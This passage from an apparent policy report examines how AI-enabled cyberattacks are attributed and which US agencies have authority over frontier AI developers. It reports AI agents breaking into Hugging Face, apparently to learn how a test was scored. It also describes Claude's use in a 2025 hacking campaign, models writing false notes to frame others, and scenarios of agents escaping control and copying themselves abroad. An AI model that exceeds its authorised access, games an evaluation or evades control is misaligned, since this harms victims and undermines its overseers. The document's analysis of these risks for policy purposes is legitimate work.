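The records show what an account did, which is not always enough to identify the person using it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, during which their requests would have appeared to come from the key's owner. Users can also reach a model through an intermediary. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and used the answers to train their models. One of those customers, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese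 military, had submitted surveillance footage of a person. An American company may therefore learn about a foreign military's work by accident, but because the requests come through another company's account, it has to infer who sent them.

In the same week as Anthropic's report, the NSA and CISA took part in a joint advisory about Chinese companies copying American AI models in this way. It was an official accusation about AI, but it was against companies and concerned copying rather than a military attack.

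Developers also see only the activity on their own products, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. They decide what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in how the public understands an attack that used their model. A government that relies on a developer's records may have to persuade the company to release them, or ask the public to trust both the company and the government's intelligence agencies.

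Developers of open-weight models lack this evidence when attackers download the models and run them on their own computers, as anyone can, because the developers never receive the instructions. Lee reports that Dream could not determine which model the attackers in Taiwan had used. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and writing malware. When hackers use a Chinese company's online service instead, the company may have records, but Lee writes that Chinese developers do not report on criminal use of their products.

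The public cases are probably unrepresentative. Anthropic can catch people who use Claude, so an attacker worried about being identified has a reason to use something else. A military planning a serious attack would have more reason than most to run its own model.

AI agents do leave another kind of record, the notes they write to keep track of long tasks. In the 2025 campaign, Claude produced files listing stolen passwords, the systems it had found and the progress of each attack, so that another operator could take over. Dream could reconstruct the Taiwan operation only because it found similar files. An investigator may learn far more from such files than from the malware alone. But the files may not show who employed the operator, and an attacker could have a model write false notes to incriminate someone else.

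### Whether anyone ordered the attack

In 2018 the governments had to decide who launched NotPetya, but nobody doubted that people had written and released it. With an AI agent, it can also be unclear whether anyone intended the harm. Baldoni (2026) argues in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators need to find out whether someone deliberately ordered the agent's harmful behavior, the agent did something its operator did not expect, the system malfunctioned, or an outsider hijacked it.

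One AI-enabled attack involved no foreign government. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. California blamed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month in *California sues OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

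If the same agents had been running in a foreign military's laboratory, Hugging Face would have seen much the same intrusion, and investigators might have traced it correctly to the military's computers. The trace would not have shown that no officer intended the attack, so investigators could have concluded that the military had attacked an American company.

The Taiwan case is a smaller example of this problem. Dream reported that the operation went beyond its primary targets to the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. The published accounts do not make clear whether a person chose those additional targets or the system added them while looking for ways in. A government would have good reason to treat a deliberate search for weaknesses in nuclear safety systems as more threatening than an agent's wide-ranging scan, even if the two looked identical in the agency's records.

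The best evidence that someone ordered an attack would be the agent's instructions, the limits its operators set and any approvals they gave. Their behavior afterward would also help, since people who discover a malfunction usually try to stop it. In the 2025 campaign, human approvals at each major step made it hard to argue that Claude had attacked anyone on its own initiative. But if a military ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would hold most of this evidence. It could admit that the agent was its own but blame a malfunction. Other governments would find that harder to disprove than Russia's flat denial over NotPetya, because they would need the military's internal records or intelligence from inside the organization.

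## Which US institutions hold authority over frontier AI

As of December 2026, the federal government's access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, depends mostly on the developers' consent. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA director decides which models are good enough at hacking that the government should see them early, but developers can decline to take part. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would audit themselves. The military has much stronger powers over foreign networks but cannot command a private developer. If an AI incident led to new powers, Congress or the president would add them to this arrangement.

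### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns protecting government computers and essential services from hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers the models themselves and requires several agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber director and science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

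The threshold measures only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

Under the order's voluntary framework, a company training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If the NSA director decides that it does, the company can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as power companies that want to fix their own systems first. The company and the government choose those partners together. The company can refuse at any step, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Section 3 gives the testers no power to delay a release, even if they conclude that the model could help someone black out a city.

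An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text asks for at most 30 days, so a developer that gave the testers one week would still be following the framework.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because it only stops officials from citing this section as their legal basis. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Congress could require licenses by statute.

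The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme can miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. They also have to trust the government to protect the answers, since a federal store of such details would attract spies. The order calls for confidentiality rules but gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

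Companies still have reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer, and if hackers later used a company's model to help shut down a hospital, the company would want to have shown the model to the NSA first.

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to compel developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. His own order did not compel developers, and it gave the NSA the decisive role in testing for hacking ability. So a defense agency had already gained influence over frontier AI without governments jointly accusing a foreign military, as they did over NotPetya.

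### Tasks for the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and Commerce

The NSA has the most influential task. Its director decides which American models are dangerous enough to count as covered. The tests are classified, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the director has set the threshold sensibly. The director also leads Cyber Command, whose forces could use the abilities that make these models dangerous. The order says there should be limits on how the government uses its access to the models, but leaves those limits to the framework.

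The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director. AI can now find flaws much faster than people can repair them. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies and agencies from scanning the same programs twice, to check that reported flaws are real and to decide which repairs come first. Companies join voluntarily. The Treasury is a surprising choice because CISA normally coordinates warnings about software flaws. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

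CISA, the civilian agency that Congress strengthened in 2018, must issue directives that speed up the defense of civilian government networks and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its directives bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used one to make agencies remove software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A directive could presumably make agencies remove an AI product too, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

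The Commerce Department has a smaller role in the order than it had under Biden. The other agencies must consult it, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), when they design the tests and the framework. Under separate, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was also to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service describes two weaknesses of those agreements, which did not provide for publishing the results or include every frontier developer.

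The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud rather than creating a new crime.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, which treats the national security agencies as customers for AI. It directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with companies to protect data centers and advanced models. The Congressional Research Service explains that this could involve sharing intelligence or testing security together. The agencies would learn a good deal about developers' defenses, but they would rely on the companies'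 cooperation to do so.

### The "super intelligence" order and the companies' accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order does not give any agency power over AI developers. According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. AI companies, by contrast, generally use "superintelligence" for a future system that surpasses human abilities.

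Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

The order could matter more if Congress acts on it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for lawmakers and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Several laws rely on the current definition, including those that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress narrowed it to the most powerful systems, those laws might no longer cover ordinary software. Wiley also warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

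The accord came out the same day. It is a two-page document that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

- controls that track a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
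- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who tests the controls
- a committee of independent board members who receive reports from all the others

Unlike Executive Order 14409, the accord covers biological and chemical risks. It also applies while a company is still training a model. But the reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a government agency. An auditor who found a serious problem would tell the directors, who have a duty to the company and a financial interest in releasing the model.

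Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal requirement now, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

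A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and has often done so when a company broke its privacy policy. The FTC might argue that a developer that signed the accord and then skipped the audits had misled its customers. That would be harder to prove than a breach of a safety law, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to the people who relied on it.

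### Bodies that exist and bodies that are still plans

After Trump's September order, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies AI tools to the armed forces, the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, announced that existing programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". The office oversees the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. It can influence the companies that sell to it by setting conditions in a contract or buying from a competitor, but a company that does not want its business can ignore it.

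The office has become harder to examine since the change. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its website, which used to list several officials, now lists only Stanley and his deputy. In late November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that this "isn't a minor detail", and others added that Congress and military users need to know who is accountable. Without a name, lawmakers would struggle to find the person responsible if Maven contributed to a bad decision.

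Trump announced on social media on 19 September that he was forming an "AI Force", as CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reported. In the same post, he called fears that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax. The similarly named Space Force needed an act of Congress in 2019 because it is a branch of the armed forces. Trump could set up an office or a task force on his own, but it could use only the powers that he and the existing departments already have.

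Trump has also chosen the director of national intelligence, who coordinates US intelligence agencies, as the White House's lead on AI. The director's statutory powers concern those agencies and their budgets, so the choice does not let the director give orders to AI companies. The role could still matter a great deal inside the government, because whoever leads on AI can influence which proposals reach the president and which department carries them out. An intelligence chief may also be quicker than a commerce official to see AI as a contest with foreign rivals.

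Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching initial readiness by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would deal with drones and robots, some of which might run on frontier models, but the memo gives it no role in overseeing the companies that develop those models.

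Cyber Command also began without new powers, and Congress later expanded its role. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" from the start. Vincent reports that creating the command requires a statute, and the Pentagon planned to discuss the authorities with Congress by the end of December. But according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The Pentagon could therefore start with a smaller organization and ask Congress for the remaining authorities later.

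### Cyber Command's AI program

Cyber Command asked Congress for $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, almost 28 times as much. The figures come from the command's budget documents, as reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). They don't show how much Congress approved.

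According to the documents, the command needs AI to sort large amounts of data, spot malicious activity and respond "faster than human operators alone can achieve". The program is therefore about using AI and does not involve testing or supervising the companies that make it.

If AI agents can scout networks and write tools for Cyber Command, as they did for the attackers in Taiwan, the money could ease the capacity shortage that Katie Sutton complained about in September. The command could then do more under the 2018 rules without new legal authority.

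The program is not well organized yet. Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green, who previously ran research at the agency that analyzes satellite images, became the command's chief AI officer in September. He was the second person to hold the post, which the command created in 2025. Current and former officials could not tell Matishak where the command's AI work was centered. One described units as each "doing their own 'home brew' thing". The NSA has had a dedicated AI security center since 2023. That head start is one reason a White House that wanted models tested would choose the NSA over the command.

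### Powers that do not need a developer's consent

Several civilian agencies can compel AI developers to act, under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The FTC can demand documents when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also order a company to delete models, as it did in 2021 with facial recognition models that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had built from its users' pictures. But the commission has to connect the model to consumer harm or deception, so its authority is poorly suited to a case where the only problem is that a model helped a foreign army.

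Federal prosecutors investigating a crime can get a developer's records with a subpoena or a search warrant. After an AI-enabled attack, this may be the most useful power because it covers the provider's logs.

The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numerical values a model learns in training and that someone would need to run a copy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department could write another rule, but export controls limit where a model goes, so a developer could keep using it in the United States.

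By July 2026, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not name the law or agency involved. If officials relied on a statute, the government has more power to stop a model than Executive Order 14409 suggests. If they relied on pressure, the episode shows how hard it can be for a company to refuse a request even when no law compels it to comply. In either case, the written rules do not fully show what the government can achieve when officials are worried enough.

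Congress could require testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a discussion draft of another that would set rules for transparency and security testing. Until Congress passes such a law, no federal agency has a general power to take a dangerous model off the market.

### Whether the military can command a developer

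None of these powers puts a private AI developer under a military commander. The NSA director, in practice a general or an admiral, can label a system as a covered frontier model, but the label does not oblige the developer to do anything. Cyber Command's authority under section 1642 applies only in "foreign cyberspace", so it does not extend to a data center in Virginia. The military can set terms when it buys a model, but the developer can turn down the contract.

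The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the Pentagon authority over AI developers. It lets the president make companies fill national defense orders before other customers' orders, and he can delegate that power to the defense secretary, a civilian. A developer might then have to supply computing capacity or a model to the Pentagon before serving anyone else, but its own managers would still run the company. The act's main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. Lawyers disagree about how far the act could go with AI, for example whether it could force a developer to build a product it does not already sell.

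The military's strongest powers and the developers' models therefore fall under separate rules. Cyber Command can disrupt a foreign army's server under a statute and a delegation from the president. If that army were using an American company's model, Cyber Command could see the company's records of that use only if the company cooperated or a civilian agency obtained them with a subpoena or warrant.

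The table shows the legal basis for each institution's powers. "Voluntary" means the developer can refuse. Presidential memoranda such as NSPM-13 count as executive orders here because a later president can revoke either. The table omits the AI Force and the Autonomous Warfare Command because neither has powers of its own.

| Institution | Test models | See developers' data | Stop a model | Act abroad |
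|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Executive order, but voluntary for developers | Voluntary | No | Statute and executive order (intelligence collection) |
| Cyber Command | No | No | No | Statute and executive order (cyber operations) |
| Treasury | Executive order (helps design the framework) | Voluntary | No | Statute (sanctions) |
| CISA | Executive order (helps design the framework) | Voluntary | Statute, on civilian federal networks only | No |
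| Commerce Department | Voluntary (NIST's agreements) | Voluntary | Statute, for exports only | Statute (export controls) |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | Statute | Statute, in cases of unfair or deceptive practices | No |
| Justice Department and FBI | No | Statute, with a subpoena or warrant | Statute, for systems used in crimes and with a court's permission | Executive order (the August 2026 program for private companies, with Homeland Security) |

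## What the NotPetya case predicts for an AI incident blamed on a foreign military

If the United States blamed a foreign military for a serious AI incident, the defense secretary and Cyber Command would probably gain more freedom to operate in foreign networks, but not control over American AI developers. Any new domestic control would more likely go to civilian agencies and the NSA, whose director also leads Cyber Command. These predictions, and the five-step mechanism behind them, are inferences from how the US government responded to earlier attacks, not findings from an official document or published study.

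The NotPetya accusation played only a minor part in the rule changes of 2018, so a forecast based on the accusation alone would be weak. The goals officials already have when an incident happens are a better guide to who will benefit from it.

### Five steps from an accusation to a lasting power

1. Governments publicly name a foreign military.
2. Officials and lawmakers treat the event as a matter of national defense, not as a crime or a faulty product.
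3. Plans that officials drafted earlier gain support.
4. The president or Congress lets someone further down the chain approve operations.
5. The new power stays in force after the event has faded from public attention.

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, but it is unclear whether naming the military in particular mattered. Section 1642 of the 2018 defense act depends on which country is attacking Americans, so an accusation against Russia's civilian spies would have met its terms equally well.

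The evidence that officials treated NotPetya as a matter of national defense is mixed. The British and Danish defense ministers compared it to warfare, but no government called it an armed attack, and the first public American response was Treasury sanctions. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this kind of argument securitization. Leaders present a problem as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the leaders can set aside ordinary rules. Many senators accepted something close to this argument about Russia's interference in the 2016 election, but few made it about NotPetya.

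The plans came first. Lawyers had argued over "traditional military activities" since at least 2011, and Cyber Command's one-page strategy was circulating on the day of the accusation. The political scientist John Kingdon found in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates in Washington often develop a solution and then wait for a problem they can use to promote it. The 2018 changes fit that description, but the problem that won support for them was mostly election interference. The clearest link to NotPetya is a remark that John Bolton, then national security adviser, made after Trump had replaced the old directive.

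Delegation is well documented, since the Pentagon's general counsel confirmed that NSPM-13 allows it. The last step, in which the new authority outlasts the crisis, is the best supported. President Biden kept the arrangement with modest changes, Congress extended section 1642 to other countries in 2022, and Pentagon officials were still citing the 2018 authority in September 2026. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows during wars and depressions and afterward shrinks only part of the way back, but military cyber authority has hardly shrunk at all.

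The record shows that drafted plans became delegated powers and that those powers lasted, but it offers little evidence that blaming the Russian military caused this. For an AI incident, it makes sense to look first at which plans have already been drafted.

### Why the precedent stops at the border

The 2018 rules widened what the military could do to foreigners. They gave Cyber Command no power over American software companies, such as the power to inspect their code, demand their records or delay their products, even though NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. Section 1642 covers only "foreign cyberspace", and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing the law at home.

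The Pentagon had complained that other departments kept it out of foreign networks, but it had not asked for such a power. If plans matter more than accusations, what the Pentagon wanted explains the outcome better than any legal barrier does, because Congress can change a law.

The plans already available in December 2026 differ from those in 2018 because they cover control of AI developers as well as operations abroad. For operations abroad, the administration has reportedly been re-examining NSPM-13, Cyber Command has asked for far more money for AI, and the Pentagon wants new authorities for its Autonomous Warfare Command. For developers, one bill would require evaluations before some models go on sale, and the NSA is already responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough for the government's voluntary tests.

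Some officials also think they could act without a new law. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that model reviews are voluntary for now, but that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab presses ahead despite safety concerns. Brown does not identify a legal basis for that right. An AI incident would test it, and NotPetya does not help predict the result because nobody claimed a similar right over Microsoft.

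### Who would gain from three kinds of incident

The table gives the prediction for three incidents. Every entry is an inference.

| Incident | Authority to act abroad | Control over developers at home | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign military uses AI to cripple infrastructure | Defense secretary and Cyber Command, through wider delegation | Little change if the attackers used a foreign model; Commerce and the FBI if they used an American one | Fairly high abroad, low at home |
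| A foreign military's AI system escapes control and causes harm in other countries | Cyber Command, for a narrow task of containment; the Treasury and State Department for talks | Civilian regulators, with the NSA testing hacking ability | Low |
| A foreign military steals or sabotages an American developer's model | The president, case by case | NSA, through security rules for developers | Moderate at home, low abroad |

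**An attack on infrastructure.** Suppose the GRU uses AI agents to shut down water and power utilities in several American states. Cyber Command would not need a new statute, because Section 1642 already covers Russia, and the president and the defense secretary could make the required finding that same day. Cyber Command would probably gain a wider delegation of authority, under which the secretary could approve operations that do more economic damage than NSPM-13 reportedly allows, or operations in which AI agents choose their own route through a foreign network. If many people died, the president might also order airstrikes, and the rules for secret cyber operations would matter less.

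Blaming any part of a foreign government would also change which departments handle the response. The August 2026 program that lets private companies hack foreign criminals excludes groups that belong to a government. Justice and Homeland Security could send companies after a gang but not after the GRU, so blaming the GRU would strengthen the case for using Cyber Command.

The domestic response would depend largely on whose model the attackers used. If the GRU ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, there would be no American developer to regulate, and Congress would probably regulate the utilities instead. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a fuel line serving the East Coast after a criminal ransomware attack. Twenty days later the Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline operators to report attacks to CISA within 12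 hours. The agency could act quickly because it already had the legal power, and it did not need to blame a foreign military.

If the attackers had rented an American model, its developer would come under pressure. The FBI can already obtain the developer's records with a warrant. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and officials could revive that proposal and extend it to AI services.

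**A system that escapes control.** Suppose the Chinese army is testing an AI agent that copies itself to rented servers in several countries and disrupts a Californian port while looking for more computing power. No officer ordered this. Section 1642 applies when a country is conducting a "campaign of attacks", which is hard to say of a government trying to stop its own software. Its aim of deterring attacks also makes little sense here, because the threat of punishment cannot prevent a malfunction nobody wanted.

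Section 1632 would probably provide enough legal authority, since it lets the defense secretary direct secret operations for almost any defensive purpose. Cyber Command would then have the new job of removing copies of the agent from servers in countries that had done nothing wrong. It might not be the best organization for this, because, as Baldoni points out, a company hosting an AI agent may be able to monitor, restrict or stop it directly. For example, a cloud provider could suspend the agent's account without breaking into anything.

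This incident would give civilian regulators their strongest case at home. Lawmakers could not easily treat runaway agents as a Chinese problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They might require developers to test how well they can contain a model before training a stronger one. The NSA would probably still lead the tests of models' hacking ability, because the June 2026 order gave it that role.

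All this depends on American officials believing that the release was an accident. If they concluded that the Chinese army had released the agent deliberately, they would respond as they would to the attack on the utilities.

**A stolen or sabotaged model.** Suppose Chinese military hackers copy an American company's best model by stealing its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Governments usually treat theft of secrets as espionage, and the United States has mostly responded to Chinese theft with criminal charges and sanctions. Cyber Command could try to delete the stolen copy, but the hackers could make another in minutes and keep it offline.

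*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a theft. In it, the president authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little because China has isolated its computers. The White House also puts military and intelligence staff on the American company's security team. A scenario is not evidence, but this one illustrates the weak point of the NotPetya precedent, which is that when the developer is the victim, the government has to supervise the company to protect it.

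The means to do that already exist, but companies take part voluntarily. NSPM-11 directs the NSA and several departments to work with companies on protecting advanced models. After a theft, the government could make accepting this help a condition of federal contracts, and Congress could later make it compulsory. The NSA would then have great influence over how developers store their models and who has access to them, though the companies' managers would still decide what to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, went much further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of its own project to build human-level AI. In December 2026 the companies were still running their own projects and had just promised to audit themselves.

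Sabotage would be closer to an attack than theft is, because it destroys something valuable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they feared it would give the rival a decisive advantage, probably starting with covert cyberattacks. If that is right, the attacker might see its action as preventing a danger, and American retaliation could bring more sabotage. Whether to retaliate is a decision for a president, who would be very unlikely to delegate it.

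### A timeline for an attack on infrastructure

The table moves the NotPetya intervals to an imagined attack on American utilities on 1 February 2027.

| Event | Time after NotPetya | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|
| A security company links the attack to known hackers | 3 days | 4 February 2027 |
| The CIA reaches its conclusion | About 4 to 5 months | June or early July 2027 |
| Governments publicly blame a military | 233 days | 22 September 2027 |
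| The Treasury announces sanctions | 261 days | 20 October 2027 |
| New cyber provisions become law | 412 days | 19 March 2028 |
| Prosecutors obtain an indictment of individual officers | 1,206 days | 22 May 2030 |

The date for new law is the least useful one, because Congress usually puts such provisions into the annual defense act. Trump signed one of these acts on 12 December 2017 and the next on 13 August 2018. An accusation on 22 September 2027 would probably come while negotiators were finishing that year's bill. Congress could add an already drafted clause and pass it by December, but a clause that still needed drafting might have to wait until the end of 2028, after a presidential election.

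A president can move much faster than that. A new delegation needs only a signature, and the public might not learn about it for years. More importantly, the order of events would differ from 2018, when governments accused Russia before the US military had the new rules it needed. Now the president and the defense secretary could secretly find in February that Russia was responsible, and Cyber Command could be wiping Russian servers seven months before anyone accused Russia in public.

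Attribution could also come sooner if an American developer had records of the attack, as Anthropic did in 2025. Deaths would add pressure to name the attacker. NotPetya mainly hit Ukraine and did most of its harm to companies, so Americans had less reason to demand an answer than they would if they lost water in February.

Attribution would be slower if the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves, because they would leave no such records. Investigators might also struggle to show that anyone had ordered the attack, and allies might want to check the evidence before joining an accusation, as some did in 2018.

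Trade could delay an accusation against China in particular. At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions and agreed to extend a trade truce due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A president who valued that deal would have reason to ask for more proof before blaming China. The United States had much less trade with Russia to protect in 2018.

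### Why the NotPetya case may be a poor guide

One case cannot establish a general rule, and other cases went differently. In May 2014, years before the NotPetya attribution, the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies and named their unit. The military's approval process did not change, and PPD-20 stayed in force for four more years. Instead, Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal companies' secrets for commercial advantage.

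Similarly, the FBI blamed North Korea's government for the attack on Sony Pictures in December 2014, and in April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury a standing power to sanction foreign hackers. New security rules followed the Colonial Pipeline attack within three weeks, although the culprits were criminals. Naming a military therefore doesn't always expand military authority, and new security rules at home can follow without it.

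These cases considerably weaken the mechanism as a causal claim, but they are consistent with its third step. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had no new approval process ready for signature in 2014, while in 2021 the transportation agency could use a power it already had. The safer prediction is that a shocking incident will help whoever already has a finished plan and the legal means to carry it out. For operations abroad, that is currently the Pentagon, but it is less obvious who that is at home.

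A related objection is that the expansion is happening anyway. The administration was already seeking more money and authority for cyber operations in 2026, without any joint accusation against a foreign military over an AI attack. If Congress grants everything the Pentagon wants in 2027, an accusation in 2028 may not lead to any new powers. An observer could then easily credit the accusation with powers that were already on their way. The order of events in the NotPetya case makes the same mistake easy.

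Prosecutors have also led the most visible recent response to hackers who worked for a foreign military. In August 2026 the FBI got a court's permission to shut down two Chinese hacking platforms whose main users included the Chinese army. Court orders are useful against hackers because they often depend on domains, accounts and servers that American companies control. But a court order has no effect on a server in a Russian barracks, and prosecutors cannot retaliate. If an attack shut off water to millions of people, the president would probably want a stronger response than seizing domains.

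The strongest reason to doubt the NotPetya precedent is the role AI developers could play. No company could have switched NotPetya off, and governments could gather much of the evidence without asking a software developer for its records. In an AI incident, the company hosting the model may see the attack first, hold the best evidence and be able to stop it. Baldoni describes a private company taking such a role in 2022, when Microsoft detected destructive malware in Ukrainian networks hours before Russia's invasion, warned the government in Kyiv and sent new protections to its customers.

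If developers can do the same with AI agents, the government will have less need for Cyber Command and more reason to depend on the developers. That could strengthen the companies' position or persuade Congress that private companies should not keep such power. The 2018 record does not show which is more likely. Developers lose this advantage when the attackers run the model themselves.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

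A direct line between governments could interrupt the mechanism before anyone makes a public accusation. The United States and China have agreed to create one, but it does not seem to exist in practice yet.

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them. In September, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News reported (*Bessent*, 2026). On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that the countries would establish a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

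Neither government defined what counts as an incident. The White House fact sheet leaves the question open (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

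Much of this was still unsettled two months later. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the alert channel as something the coming talks in Shenzhen would create. Public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the summit and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

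Such a line could help in a near miss like the one described in 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that retells a CNN story. An American intelligence analyst reportedly used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The article suggests that CNN's story led to the channel. The timing fits, since the story was published two days before the September talks, but Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May.

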